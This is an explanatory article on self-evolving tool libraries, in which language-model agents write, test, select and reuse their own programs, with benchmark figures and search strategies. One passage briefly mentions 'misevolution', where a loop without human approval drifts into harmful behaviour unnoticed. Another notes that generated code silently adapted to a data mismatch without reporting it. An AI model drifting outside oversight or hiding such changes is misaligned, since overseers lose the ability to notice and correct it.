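# Self-evolving tool systems: how language models write, test, select and accumulate their own tools

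## What a self-evolving tool library is

A self-evolving tool library is a collection of small programs that a language-model agent writes for its own work, tests, and keeps for later tasks. Later programs can build on earlier ones, so the agent can do more without anyone retraining its model. Researchers have built such libraries for video games, data analysis, software engineering and robot control. Most of this work is very recent, and its terminology isn't yet standard.

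A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The program runs the command and returns the output to the model as text. This repeats until the model gives an answer or reaches a step limit. In a survey of the field, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast the model's single pass over a fixed input with the agent's many steps, with feedback between them.

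Suppose an agent answers questions about a folder of spreadsheets. Many of the sheets open with a title, a note on sources and some blank lines, so the column names don't appear until the sixth row. An ordinary loading routine treats the first row as the header and returns a table with the wrong column names. The agent prints the raw rows, spots the problem, writes a few lines of code to skip the preamble, and answers the question. When the session ends, that code is lost, and the agent has to work out the same fix again for the next question about a similar sheet.

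*Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. It describes TEAL, a system that builds tools for agents working over a data lake, a large unsorted store of tables and files. One test question asked for the calcium reading at the lowest value of a dust measure in a climate workbook whose header was on row six. Without a library, the agent failed in all three attempts, including one where it found the columns but misaligned the header. With a library that included a workbook loader, it answered correctly every time. The researchers chose this one question as an illustration, so it is evidence of how the library works but not of how much it helps on average.

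A tool is a named program that the agent can run in one action and that stays available from task to task, so the few lines of code that the agent threw away were not yet a tool. The tool library is the stored collection of such programs, together with the descriptions an agent uses to find and use them. In systems like TEAL, one agent (the worker) solves the tasks and other agents build the library for it. A trajectory is the record of the worker's steps, tool calls and results on one task. Here it would include the raw rows that the worker printed and the wrong column names it got at first. An evaluator scores a new program before anyone relies on it. It can be a set of unit tests, a comparison with known answers, or another language model that reads the results. A simple evaluator for the loader could give it a workbook with the header on row six and check the column names it returns.

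### The loop

These systems propose, test, select, store and reuse tools in a cycle. In TEAL, a critic agent reads a batch of trajectories, notices that the worker struggles with sheets whose headers are displaced, and proposes a loader that detects the header row. A second agent writes the code and runs unit tests on it. The worker then answers the same questions again with the loader available, and TEAL applies a fixed rule to the before-and-after results to decide whether to keep, repair or drop the loader. This rule, the selection criterion, varies considerably between systems. If TEAL keeps the loader, it saves it with a note on when to call it, so the worker can handle the next sheet with displaced headers in one call instead of several steps.

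Reusing tools also produces new trajectories, which are used in the next round. Yang and colleagues report that one catalogue-search tool was revised fourteen times, and that they could trace each revision to something that had happened to a worker. In one case, the worker had resorted to listing directories by hand to collect the yearly editions of a table, so the revised tool returned all the editions together.

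The whole cycle fits in one line:

L(t+1) = f(L(t), trajectories, feedback)

Two broader surveys, *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) and *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025), use an equation of this form for the entire agent, which consists of its model, memory, tools and the way these parts connect. The equation above is the special case in which only the library changes.

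| Symbol | Meaning | In the spreadsheet example |
|---|---|---|
| t | The number of the round | One batch of questions (five at a time in TEAL) |
| L(t) | The library before the round | A file-search tool and its description, but no loader |
| trajectories | Records of the worker's runs | Runs in which the worker took a title line for the header |
| feedback | Evidence on how well the worker and the candidate do | Unit-test results, and a comparison of runs with and without the loader |
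| f | The whole procedure from reading the records to the final decision | The agents that propose, write and check the loader, plus the rule for keeping it |
| L(t+1) | The library after the round | The old tools plus the loader, or the old tools alone if the loader failed |

The notation slightly simplifies the practice. Some feedback exists only once there is a candidate to test, so a single application of f already contains a smaller cycle of writing and rerunning. People wrote TEAL's f, and it stays fixed, but Lin and colleagues allow for systems in which parts of f belong to the thing it modifies, such as an agent that rewrites its own rule for making changes. The surveys also use τ differently. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of changing skill libraries, has nearly the same equation, but its τ is the event that triggers an update (a failure, a timer or the end of a task),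 while the other two surveys use τ for the trajectory.

What should f aim at? Gao and colleagues define the goal as the highest total performance over a sequence of tasks, which for a library comes to

maximise over f: the sum over j of U(L(j), task j)

where U is a score for how well the agent does on task j with the library it has at that point. The sum matters. A loader that always skips five rows would answer today's question perfectly and wreck the next one, where the header sits on row three. Success on the task that prompted a tool is therefore weak evidence that the tool belongs in the library.

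### Three conditions

Many systems save things, but Lin and colleagues count a system as self-evolving only if it meets three conditions. A signal of success or failure must direct its changes. Those changes must persist and affect its behaviour in later sessions. The system must also decide when and what to change without a person approving each step, although people may still set the outer limits.

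Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, meets all three. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe how the language model GPT-4 picks a task suited to the agent's current situation, writes a program for it, and runs the program in the game. GPT-4 uses error messages and messages from the game to revise the program. The program enters the store only if a second instance of GPT-4 judges that it achieved the task. Voyager therefore has a directing signal, its programs persist, and no human approves them.

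An agent that appends every interaction to a memory file does not qualify. It has persistence and autonomy, but nothing separates useful entries from useless ones. The spreadsheet agent would not qualify either if it saved every script it wrote, including the broken ones. Human feedback directed the training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and the results lasted, but Lin and colleagues exclude it because people stayed in control of the process.

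The third condition is the hardest to apply. TEAL runs without human approval, but its designers fixed the schedule and freeze the library before testing the worker on new questions. On a strict reading, the system chooses what to change but not when. Gao and colleagues treat full autonomy as an aspiration and place existing systems on a scale from "proto-evolution" to "strong" self-evolution, which seems a more accurate description of the field. The condition also matters for safety, because a loop that runs without human approval can drift into harmful behaviour unnoticed, which researchers call misevolution.

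### Weights, tools and skill files

Adding a loader to the library changes only what the agent can call. It doesn't train the model, which would mean adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces. Yang and colleagues call their library-building phase "training" even though it leaves the weights unchanged.

If the loader drops the last row of every sheet, someone can fix the code or delete the tool. Weight updates can't be edited this way, and Lin and colleagues note that they can't be rolled back precisely. A library can also be reused in other programs. Yang and colleagues built one in OpenHands, a program for running coding agents, and used it unchanged in three other such programs with the same model, Sonnet 5. Accuracy rose by 16.3, 4.4 and 2.6 percentage points, though the smallest gain is about the size of the variation between repeated runs.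 Libraries and weight updates can also be combined, as in the systems Li describes, where a slower second loop trains the library's contents into the model.

Tools also differ from skill files, which are written instructions for an agent on how to do something or when to use a tool. A skill file for the loader might contain an instruction for the worker to try it on any workbook with several sheets before writing its own parser. A common format is a folder containing a SKILL.md document, with a short description for finding the skill, fuller instructions, and sometimes scripts.

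Authors use "tool" and "skill" in conflicting ways. Li counts six meanings of "skill" in current papers, from program code to trained add-ons for a model, and mostly reserves "tool" for things the agent gets from outside. He would call the loader a skill, while Yang and colleagues call it a tool and keep "skill" for the prose. Their usage is easier to remember because it separates what the agent runs (a tool) from what it reads (a skill file).

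The distinction between code and text matters because much of the 2026 evidence concerns text. Of the 35 representative methods in Li's main table, eight store executable code in the plain sense, while about a dozen store written lessons or SKILL.md packages. Code can be tested directly, but a written lesson can only be tested by seeing whether the agent does better after reading it. Findings about how agents search a crowded collection probably carry over from skill files to tools, but findings about how to check an entry may not.

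In practice, a working library needs both tools and written guidance. When Yang and colleagues removed the guidance but kept the tools, the gain over an agent with no library fell from 9.3 points to 5.5 on KramaBench, a set of data-analysis questions. The tools alone provided more than half of the benefit on that benchmark.

### From genetic programming to tool-building agents

Evolving programs is a much older idea than language models. In genetic programming, which John Koza did most to popularise around 1990, a computer starts with a population of random programs, scores each on a task, and makes new ones by altering the better scorers or swapping pieces between them. Koza later let the evolving programs contain their own subroutines, an early form of reuse. But the changes were random, and most made the programs worse. A language model, by contrast, can read the task description and the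 error message before it proposes a change.

Voyager, published in 2023, keeps a growing library of programs. It files each program under a numerical summary of its description and retrieves the five closest matches for a new task, so that a program for crafting a complex item can use those for simpler ones. Wang and colleagues tested the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With its library, it solved each task in about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 and failed one run. The library made almost no difference early in the original game, where reaching stone tools took 11 rounds with it and 9 without. One run in three reached diamond tools with the library, and none did without it. Three runs per condition is thin evidence, but the pattern makes sense because the library has few programs to reuse early on.

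In the same month, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, split the work between a strong model and a weaker, much cheaper one. GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three solved examples of a task, checked it on three more, and packaged it with sample calls. GPT-3.5 Turbo then only had to turn each new problem into a call to that function. The tasks included sorting words and finding a meeting time that suits everyone. The paper reports that this pairing performed about as well as GPT-4 in both roles, at a much lower cost, because the expensive step happens only once for each type of task. In the spreadsheet example, a costly model would write the loader and a cheap one would use it a thousand times. A third model, the dispatcher, looked for a suitable stored tool and flagged tasks that had none. The design allowed for a human to supply answers for those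 tasks, so the system was not quite fully autonomous.

*CREATOR* (2023), from the same month, had the model write a documented tool for each query, such as a general solver for three equations with three unknowns, before it dealt with the particular numbers. Lin and colleagues list it with Voyager as meeting all three conditions, but its persistence seems doubtful if the model writes a new tool for every question.

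Systems built in 2025 extended tool-making to open-ended work. Examples include Alita, a general-purpose assistant, and Live-SWE-agent, which repairs software. Gao and colleagues call these systems reactive because they write a tool on the spot or look for usable open-source code when they meet something they cannot do. Research then increased sharply. Li's collection of 124 papers on changing skill libraries, which he doesn't claim is exhaustive, has two from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

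Some of the newest systems also store evaluators in the library. *DexAgent* (2026), a system for robot hands, stores functions that produce a pose or a motion alongside functions that accept or reject the result in simulation. It improves either kind by modifying a copy and keeping the original. The same loop can also build a library of attack programs, adding those that defeat an opponent.

Data analysis raises a difficulty that reactive systems mostly avoid. Yang and colleagues point out that when an agent cannot continue without a tool, such as a program to download a transcript, it will use the tool at once, and the task provides a first test. The spreadsheet agent can always parse the sheet by hand, though slowly and with some mistakes. Nothing forces it to write the loader, and a loader that runs without errors may still not be worth having.

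## How a model proposes and writes a new tool

The spreadsheet agent doesn't strictly need its loader, so something else has to prompt it to write one. Some systems write a tool only when a task stalls without one. Others look through finished work for steps that agents keep repeating, or for reasoning worth turning into code. The timing affects how much evidence the model has. An agent in the middle of a task sees one problem and perhaps one error message, while a system that reads fifty old trajectories can tell whether the problem is common.

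A model that sees only a worker's score has to guess what to change and run a new evaluation to test each guess. If the worker gets 40% of its spreadsheet questions right, for example, the model can't tell from the score that misread headers caused most of the failures. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such search by an earlier system at about $500, with only 20 sample tasks. Its own system gives the designing agent the full trajectories, the evaluator's output and the state of the files, with an index of errors and failed tests so that the agent can go straight to the relevant parts.

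With that evidence, the agent can also conclude that no tool is needed. Hao and colleagues found agents that judged a statistical model by its accuracy on its own training data, and a written rule was enough to address this. Other agents committed their code changes too early and submitted an empty patch, and adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by more than 2%. A new tool made sense for repetitive or error-prone steps, such as checking each time that a solution was non-empty and would run. ReCreate also waits until it has a batch of proposals and applies only what generalises, which should filter out tools that fit a single task.

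### What the model has to produce

Many of these systems package their tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting models to outside programs and data. An MCP server, a program that follows the standard, can list each of its tools on request with a name, a description and the accepted inputs. The worker chooses from this list without reading the code, so a good tool with a vague description may go unused.

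The loader's interface could take a file path and a sheet name and return the table along with the row where the loader found the header. In the description, the model would recommend the loader for workbooks whose column names start below the first row. The model would also write the code, list any packages it needs, and add a unit test. A tool for searching thousands of sheets might also need a prebuilt index, which someone would have to rebuild when the files change.

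Systems often separate design from coding. The tool-writing prompt in *Mem²Evolve* (2026) supplies the tool's name, description, core logic, inputs and output format, so the model only has to implement them. The prompt also instructs the model to solve the current task directly and to put correctness ahead of "premature generalization". This is sensible for getting code to run, but it works against reuse, since a loader that always skips five rows would be acceptable if it worked on the current file.

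Some of what an agent learns shouldn't become code. *Phronix* (2026) describes a system that turns deterministic behaviour into tools and keeps judgment that depends on context as written skills. For example, a tool can find a spreadsheet's header row, since that task is mostly deterministic, but advice on whether "revenue" means the same thing in two companies' spreadsheets belongs in a skill file.

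### Tools for tasks that have stalled

Alita, the general-purpose assistant from 2025, starts with little more than a web-browsing agent and the means to write and run code. It compares each question with a description of its own abilities and lists the tools it lacks. Its designers made this an explicit step because models tend to overestimate what they can do. Alita then searches the web for open-source code, writes a script for the missing tool, and writes a second script that installs the required packages. It runs the code in an isolated environment. If the installation fails, it tries looser version requirements, and if those fail too, it discards the tool. If a script produces the expected output, Alita turns it into an MCP server for later tasks.

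The main test was GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Alita's best score with one attempt per question was 75.15%, which *Phronix* cites. A higher score of 87.27% is also cited, but *Autogenesis* (2026) points out that it counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, and that published GAIA scores come from agents with different models, tools and budgets.

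A fairer baseline is another agent that uses the same model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its main model, Alita scored 72.73% in one attempt. On the same 165 public questions, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 56.4% for another general agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 64.2% with the model on its "High" setting. The gap is roughly 8 to 16 points, but the two agents differ in more than tool-making. For example, Alita also used a second model, GPT-4o.

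Giving Alita's finished tools to a simpler agent raised that agent's GAIA score from 27.9% to 33.9% with GPT-4o, and from 21.8% to 29.1% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. However, Alita had written the tools while working on the same GAIA questions, so a tool could contain part of the answer to a particular question. The result suggests that a weak model can run tools it might have struggled to write, but it is much weaker evidence that the tools help with new questions.

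*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no tools. A manager agent looks for suitable tools in the library and asks a developer agent to write any that are missing. A third agent, the executor, then works on the question. If it finds partway through that it needs another tool, such as a parser for an unfamiliar file type, it pauses until the manager supplies one. The system works on several questions in parallel and afterwards merges tools that do the same job.

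Yunjue Agent has no access to correct answers while it builds its library. Li and colleagues argue that tools are a good place to begin self-improvement without such answers, because a program either runs or throws an exception. But running without an exception seems too weak a test of quality. The routine that mistakes a title line for the header passes this test and returns the wrong column names.

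Yunjue Agent runs on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its reported gains over that model with web search and a Python interpreter vary by benchmark. The score rose from 56.6 to 73.5 on DeepSearchQA, which requires long web searches, and from 49.9 to 65.0 on FinSearchComp, a set of financial research questions. It rose only from 45.8 to 48.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, perhaps because a new program helps less when the difficulty lies in knowledge or reasoning. Li and colleagues took most baseline scores from other publications, and their system also divides the work among several agents. Running the same agents with a fixed set of tools would give a cleaner estimate of the new tools' effect.

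Yunjue Agent wrote only 97 tools for the 2,500 exam questions, about one for every 26. Its most heavily used tools across all five benchmarks included a web search, a page reader and a calculator for mathematical expressions, which designers usually supply to ordinary agents from the start. When the researchers ran the other four benchmarks with the exam library already in place, the agent wrote 23 new tools instead of 34 on DeepSearchQA, 8 instead of 18 on FinSearchComp, and none on the two benchmarks that had previously needed 13 and 16. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 3.7 points, so the benefit of starting with the exam library was mainly that the agent had fewer tools to write.

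### Turning one solution into a reusable tool

*Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups Live-SWE-agent, the software-repair agent, with CREATOR as systems that write programs during a task but don't keep them. Such a program needs no description for a future reader, but it has to save more work within that task than it takes to write.

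Shen and colleagues built a system called UCT that turns a model's reasoning into reusable code. Suppose a model is working through a geometry problem and needs the area of a polygon from the coordinates of its corners. If it searches for a suitable tool and finds none, it issues a "build ticket", a short summary of the context and the sub-problem. A separate loop then writes the code and a test script in one pass, runs the test in a sandbox (an isolated environment), and sends the code and the result to a second model for review. The tool enters the library only if it passes both the test and the review. Because the loop is separate, its debugging output doesn't clutter the model's work on the original problem. The same model writes the code and the test, so one misunderstanding could affect both, but the second model's review offers some protection against this.

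The researchers tested UCT on 959 questions in mathematics, science and image understanding, after filtering out questions that a model could answer from memory.

| Method, all with Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking unless noted | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 60.2% |
| CREATOR | 67.5% |
| CRAFT, another tool-writing system | 69.1% |
| UCT | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning without tools | 52.4% |
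| Gemini 2.5 Pro with UCT | 73.4% |

Review accounts for a good part of the gain. UCT's build loop scored 69.1% without the reviewing model and 77.3% with it, and merging and pruning the library later raised the score to 83.2%. These numbers need some caution because the scores without the reviewer are identical to CRAFT's in mathematics, in science and overall, so the paper may have used one set of results for both. The baseline also had no tools, whereas UCT came with ready-made ones for cropping images and searching the web.

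Shen and colleagues built a library of 207 tools before the test, so the 23-point gain does not measure what a model can write on the spot. They describe the questions they used to build it only as "extensive data from the Internet". The test questions came from public benchmarks, so some overlap is hard to rule out. The evidence that the tools can be reused is stronger. During the test, 93.1% were used at least once and 77.1% at least ten times, so few were fitted to a single problem.

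### How good the first attempt is

A rise in the final score doesn't show whether the tools were good, because the score also depends on the skill of the model using them. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested tool-writing separately from tool use. They collected 86 working MCP servers with 508 tools, covering areas such as databases, finance and travel. They gave the model under test a description of what users needed, and it had to design the interface and write the code.

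Xia and colleagues write the task as two linked predictions:

P(interface, code | request) = P(interface | request) × P(code | interface)

An error in a tool's interface carries over into its code. If the model designs a loader with no way to choose a sheet, even perfect code behind that interface will fail on a workbook with several sheets. Separating interface design from coding also lets researchers give a model the correct interface and test only its coding.

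The benchmark has four levels. The first, interface compliance, checks whether the server returns a readable list of tools, and a companion measure checks whether the server starts and keeps responding. The second compares the invented interfaces with those of the original tools. The third measures functional correctness with 9,441 unit tests, which the model can't see while it writes. These tests have a relaxed version and a strict one that includes invalid inputs and boundary cases. The fourth measures usefulness. A fixed and fairly small model (a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3) solves tasks with the new tools, and another language model compares the results with the same model's results using the original tools.

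Each model wrote its tools under two conditions. In the first, it had a single attempt. In the second, it could run its code, read the errors and make repairs for up to ten steps. The table gives the scores in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable list of tools | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.86 → 0.88 |
| Server runs | 0.76 → 0.94 | 0.14 → 0.98 | 0.74 → 0.76 |
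| Interface matches the original | 0.69 → 0.87 | 0.12 → 0.91 | 0.68 → 0.69 |
| Unit tests, relaxed | 0.28 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.45 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Unit tests, strict | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.26 | 0.13 → 0.15 |
| Usefulness for tasks | 0.37 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.43 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest usefulness score of any model in both conditions, but its single attempts passed only 16% of the strict tests. Repair helped Gemini 3 Flash most, raising the share of its servers that ran from 14% to 98%. Most of its early failures were therefore crashes that an error message could expose. GPT-4.1 had fewer crashes to fix and gained much less.

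Repair did less to improve correctness. Even after ten steps, the best models' tools still failed about three quarters of the strict tests. A loader that crashes on an empty file produces an error message the model can use, but one that silently drops the last row does not. Such tools can still be useful, probably because everyday tasks rarely involve boundary cases.

These results may understate models' ability. Many of the unit tests come from recorded calls to the original tools, so a sensible tool with a different design could fail them. The newest models tested also date from late 2025, and current ones would probably do better. The discussion in *Tool-Genesis* gives Gemini 3 Flash a strict-test score of 0.726 after repair, but the results table gives 0.255. The figures above come from the table.

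### Replacing code that an agent keeps rewriting

A model can write a much better first version of a tool when it can look at real data and check its work against known answers. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Amazon uses in a warehouse to diagnose alarms at the loading dock, for example when robots stand idle because of a blocked conveyor. The agent follows a written procedure with 44 checks and 19 possible actions. Originally, a sub-agent wrote new code for each check at every alarm, usually over 10 to 20 turns, even though neither the procedure nor the databases had changed since the last one. The researchers replaced this repeated coding with one prewritten tool per check.

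A sub-agent first works through three sample cases on live data, producing a record of its queries, the field names and values it found, and whether its verdicts were right. A second model reads this record and the written procedure, then writes the tool. The pipeline runs the tool on labelled cases, a model diagnoses the failures, and the tool-writing model tries again, for up to three rounds.

Kujanpää and colleagues counted a tool as correct only if it gave the right verdict on every case in a separate test set. With the written procedure alone, GLM-4.7 produced a correct tool 75.7% of the time. Adding the record of real runs raised the figure to 84.9%, adding the repair loop instead raised it to 89.3%, and adding both raised it to 94.5%. The smaller GLM-4.7 Flash reached only 65.8% with both. Just five labelled cases per check were enough to reach 91.8% in a test with the stronger Claude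 Opus 4.6.

Repair can also make a tool worse. One check required the average of the last five minutes of data. The first version mishandled only the boundary of the time window and failed six cases. After two rounds of repair, the tool failed fewer of the labelled cases, but it no longer followed the procedure because it averaged over ten minutes.

In production, the prewritten tools cut the median time to handle an alarm by 42% with the model Qwen3 32B. When the researchers replayed 1,500 historical alarms, the tools cut the error rate from 2.8% to 1.8% with Qwen3 32B and from 1.7% to 0.8% with GLM-4.5-Air. The second drop is the 53% reduction that the paper highlights, so its headline figures for speed and errors come from different models. The tools prevented only about one error per hundred alarms, but that can still be worthwhile in a warehouse, where a wrong diagnosis may lead to an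 expensive action that is hard to reverse.

### Why a fixed tool varies less

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same instruction can produce different code each time. Kujanpää and colleagues looked at alarms where the old and new versions of the agent disagreed. The code-writing sub-agent had sometimes used a similar but wrong metric, or averaged over a group when the procedure required checking each item. At other times it reached the right conclusion but reported it incorrectly.

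Small risks like these add up. Suppose newly written code gets each check right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and an alarm needs ten checks. The chance that all ten are right is 0.99^10, about 90%, so about one alarm in ten contains a mistake. A fixed tool gives the same output for the same input, so once it has passed a test on some kind of case, it won't later get that case wrong because the model wrote the code differently.

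A drawback of fixed tools is that a flawed one makes the same mistake every time. Of the 44 tools in the warehouse, 42 passed every test case. In repeated runs of the pipeline, failing tools typically missed one to three edge cases out of roughly 200. Repeated mistakes are easier to find, though. When one data source switched from percentages to decimals without notice, so that 75 became 0.75, a monitoring agent caught the change from the tool's logged values. In another case, a field had a different type in production than in testing. Newly generated code had adapted to the difference without reporting it, while the fixed tool raised an exception that exposed the mismatch. When a tool fails like this, the agent can still write its own code, so one broken tool doesn't stop the diagnosis.

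### When a tool costs more than it saves

A tool has to save more over its lifetime than it cost to build. The break-even number of uses is

N = B / (c₀ − c₁)

where B is the cost of building the tool, c₀ is the cost of one use without it, and c₁ is the cost of one use with it. If c₁ isn't lower than c₀, the tool never pays for itself on cost alone.

In the warehouse study, building the full library took about 800,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word, and the unit in which language model use is usually priced). The tools cut the agent's output from 14,998 tokens per alarm to 6,225, a saving of 8,773. At that rate, the savings would match the tokens used to build the library after roughly 91 alarms, and the agent had used its tools on more than 5,000.

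This calculation leaves out the work of the experts who specified the logic behind the labels and the people who reviewed the tools before release. Kujanpää and colleagues also don't say whether the 800,000 tokens include the text that the models read, and the models that build the tools differ in price from those that use them. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, the break-even point would be about 910 alarms, well below the number the agent has handled.

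The average hides differences between tools. Each of the 44 took about 18,000 tokens to build. A tool that checks a common fault will soon save that many, while one for a rarely used branch of the procedure may never do so. Failed candidates also use tokens. If only one candidate in four is good enough to keep, each accepted tool takes four times as many tokens to produce and needs four times as many uses to break even.

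A reasonable tool like the spreadsheet loader can use more tokens than it saves. Suppose the loader takes 20,000 tokens to write and test, and parsing a sheet takes 1,500 tokens without it but 300 with it. It saves 1,200 tokens per sheet and breaks even after 17 sheets. But suppose only one question in ten involves such a sheet, and the worker reads the loader's 100-token description on every question. The average saving per question is then 120 tokens minus 100 for the description, or 20 tokens, so the loader needs 1,000 questions to break even. A library that shows the worker only the relevant descriptions would avoid most of this overhead.

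Whether a tool is worth writing depends on more than token use. If an agent can't answer a question without a tool, a single use may justify writing it, which is why it can make sense for systems like Alita to write tools on demand. A warehouse may also accept higher total token use in exchange for a faster answer. The case for a tool is weakest when the task is rare, the ordinary code is short, or the data format changes so often that the tool needs constant repair.

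An unclear instruction can also waste the effort put into writing a tool. In the warehouse study, four of the 44 checks caused almost all the remaining failures. Three involved unusual cases that neither the procedure nor the labels covered, and the fourth involved the ambiguous averaging rule. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tools, extra labelled cases raised the success rate from 94.5% to 96.6%, and clearer wording in the procedure raised it to 99.9%.

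## How programs are varied and searched over generations

In the warehouse study, a model had up to three rounds to repair each tool, and every round began from the latest version. Other systems use evolutionary search. They continue for hundreds of rounds, keep many versions of a program and sometimes return to an old one. The program the model starts from is the parent, and the changed version is a candidate until the system accepts it. A generation is one round of proposing, testing and selecting, and the archive stores earlier programs that can become parents.

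Most of the evidence comes from attempts to make one program as good as possible, such as a rule for scheduling jobs in a data centre. An everyday tool like the spreadsheet loader needs much less work, so these results only partly apply to it.

### The language model as the operator

An operator turns parent programs into new candidates. In genetic programming, the operator was a random change to the code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea of using a language model as the operator to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 system.

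In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the model receives the parent program with its scores, a few other programs that did well, and instructions for the reply. The prompt can also include the output of the parent's last run. For the loader, the prompt might contain the code, a score of 0.6 on some test workbooks, and the error message from a workbook with merged cells. The model replies with a change, and the system applies it and scores the result.

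For a small edit, the model returns only the passages to be changed and their replacements, which uses few tokens and leaves the rest of the program intact. A full rewrite returns the whole program, so it uses more tokens but makes it easier to change the approach. AlphaEvolve normally uses edits but can switch to rewrites when the code is short or needs larger changes. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) suspect that relying on edits makes ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, slow to improve at first.

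Recombination makes one candidate from two or more parents. A language model can read one spreadsheet loader that finds headers well and another that handles several sheets, then write a loader that does both, rather than swapping pieces at random. This can happen in AlphaEvolve whenever the prompt includes other programs as inspiration, and ShinkaEvolve shows the model six such programs alongside the parent.

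A written diagnosis gives the model a reason for the change. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes GEPA, which runs the parent program on a small batch of test cases, records what happened, and has a model reflect on the failures in ordinary language before it revises the code. For the loader, a useful diagnosis would be that it treats the first row containing text as the header. Diagnosis probably helps most when a reader can identify the causes of failures, and less when the only feedback is a single number.

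The model can also introduce ideas that no parent contains. Cheng and colleagues used GEPA to find a way to spread work across the processors that run a large language model. GEPA produced a solution that chooses how many copies of each component to run, based on Hamilton's apportionment, a method from political science for dividing seats among states.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems on 16 tasks and used a language model to sort every edit into nine types. The most common type was adjusting numerical constants. Edits that brought in an outside library, made the code more efficient or changed its structure were more likely to raise the score. The model's labels agreed well with a human check overall but poorly for outside libraries, so the finding about libraries is less reliable.

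Pelleriti and colleagues also found that about 30% of the lines added during search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. This happened in nearly every run. A likely reason is that the model is shown only a few of the earlier programs at a time, so it lacks the information to recognize when it is undoing previous work.

### Choosing the next parent

The search strategies all repeat the cycle of proposing, testing and selecting until the budget runs out, then return the best program. They differ in how they choose a parent and what they keep.

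| Strategy | Parent | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a single lineage | The latest version | The latest version |
| Greedy choice | The best program so far | The best program, until a candidate beats it |
| Score-weighted sampling | A random draw that favours high scores | Many programs, including weaker ones |
| Separate populations, or islands | A draw from one population | Several populations, which exchange copies of their best programs |
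| MAP-Elites | A draw from the filled cells of a grid | The best program in each cell |

Single-lineage repair takes little compute and works well when an error message makes the fix obvious. But each repair starts from the previous one, even if that one was bad, as with the warehouse tool that ended up averaging over ten minutes of data instead of five. Greedy choice avoids this by returning to the best version so far, but it gets stuck when no single change to that version improves the score.

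Score-weighted sampling gives weaker programs a chance. A common rule is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / sum over j of exp(s(j)/T)

where p(i) is the probability of choosing program i as the parent, s(i) is its score, and T, the temperature, controls how much the scores matter. Take three programs with scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and set T to 0.1. The exponentials are e⁵, e⁶ and e⁷, or about 148, 403 and 1,097. Dividing each by their total of 1,648 gives about 9%, 24% and 67%.

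| Score | Greedy | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 9% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 24% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 67% | 37% | 33% |

The rule approaches greedy choice as the temperature falls and uniform choice as it rises. The selection probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. At T = 0.1, a program that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to become the parent. If the same program's score varies by 0.1 between test runs, that lead may be due to chance, so a higher temperature or more testing is needed when scores are noisy.

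Even with weighted sampling, one early success can supply most of the parents until the archive holds little except variations on it. Islands delay this by running several searches side by side. Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), has five islands arranged in a ring, with up to five programs on each. It copies top programs to neighbouring islands after every 50 new candidates. Vesper draws 70% of parents from the top fifth by score and 30% from the rest. On a full island the top fifth is a single program, so each of the other four has a 7.5% chance of being drawn if Vesper chooses evenly among them.

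MAP-Elites preserves variety more directly. The designer chooses features of a program other than its score, and these become the axes of a grid. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. The system measures these features to find each candidate's cell, then stores the candidate if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there. A short, simple loader that scores 0.5 can survive alongside a long, complex one that scores 0.7 because they occupy different cells.

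The choice of features matters a lot. If two loaders differ in length only because one has more comments, a grid based on length would preserve two copies of the same idea. GEPA instead draws parents from programs that no other program beats on every test case. If only one loader can read a workbook with merged cells, GEPA keeps it as a possible parent even if its average score is poor.

### Why a weak program can be a useful ancestor

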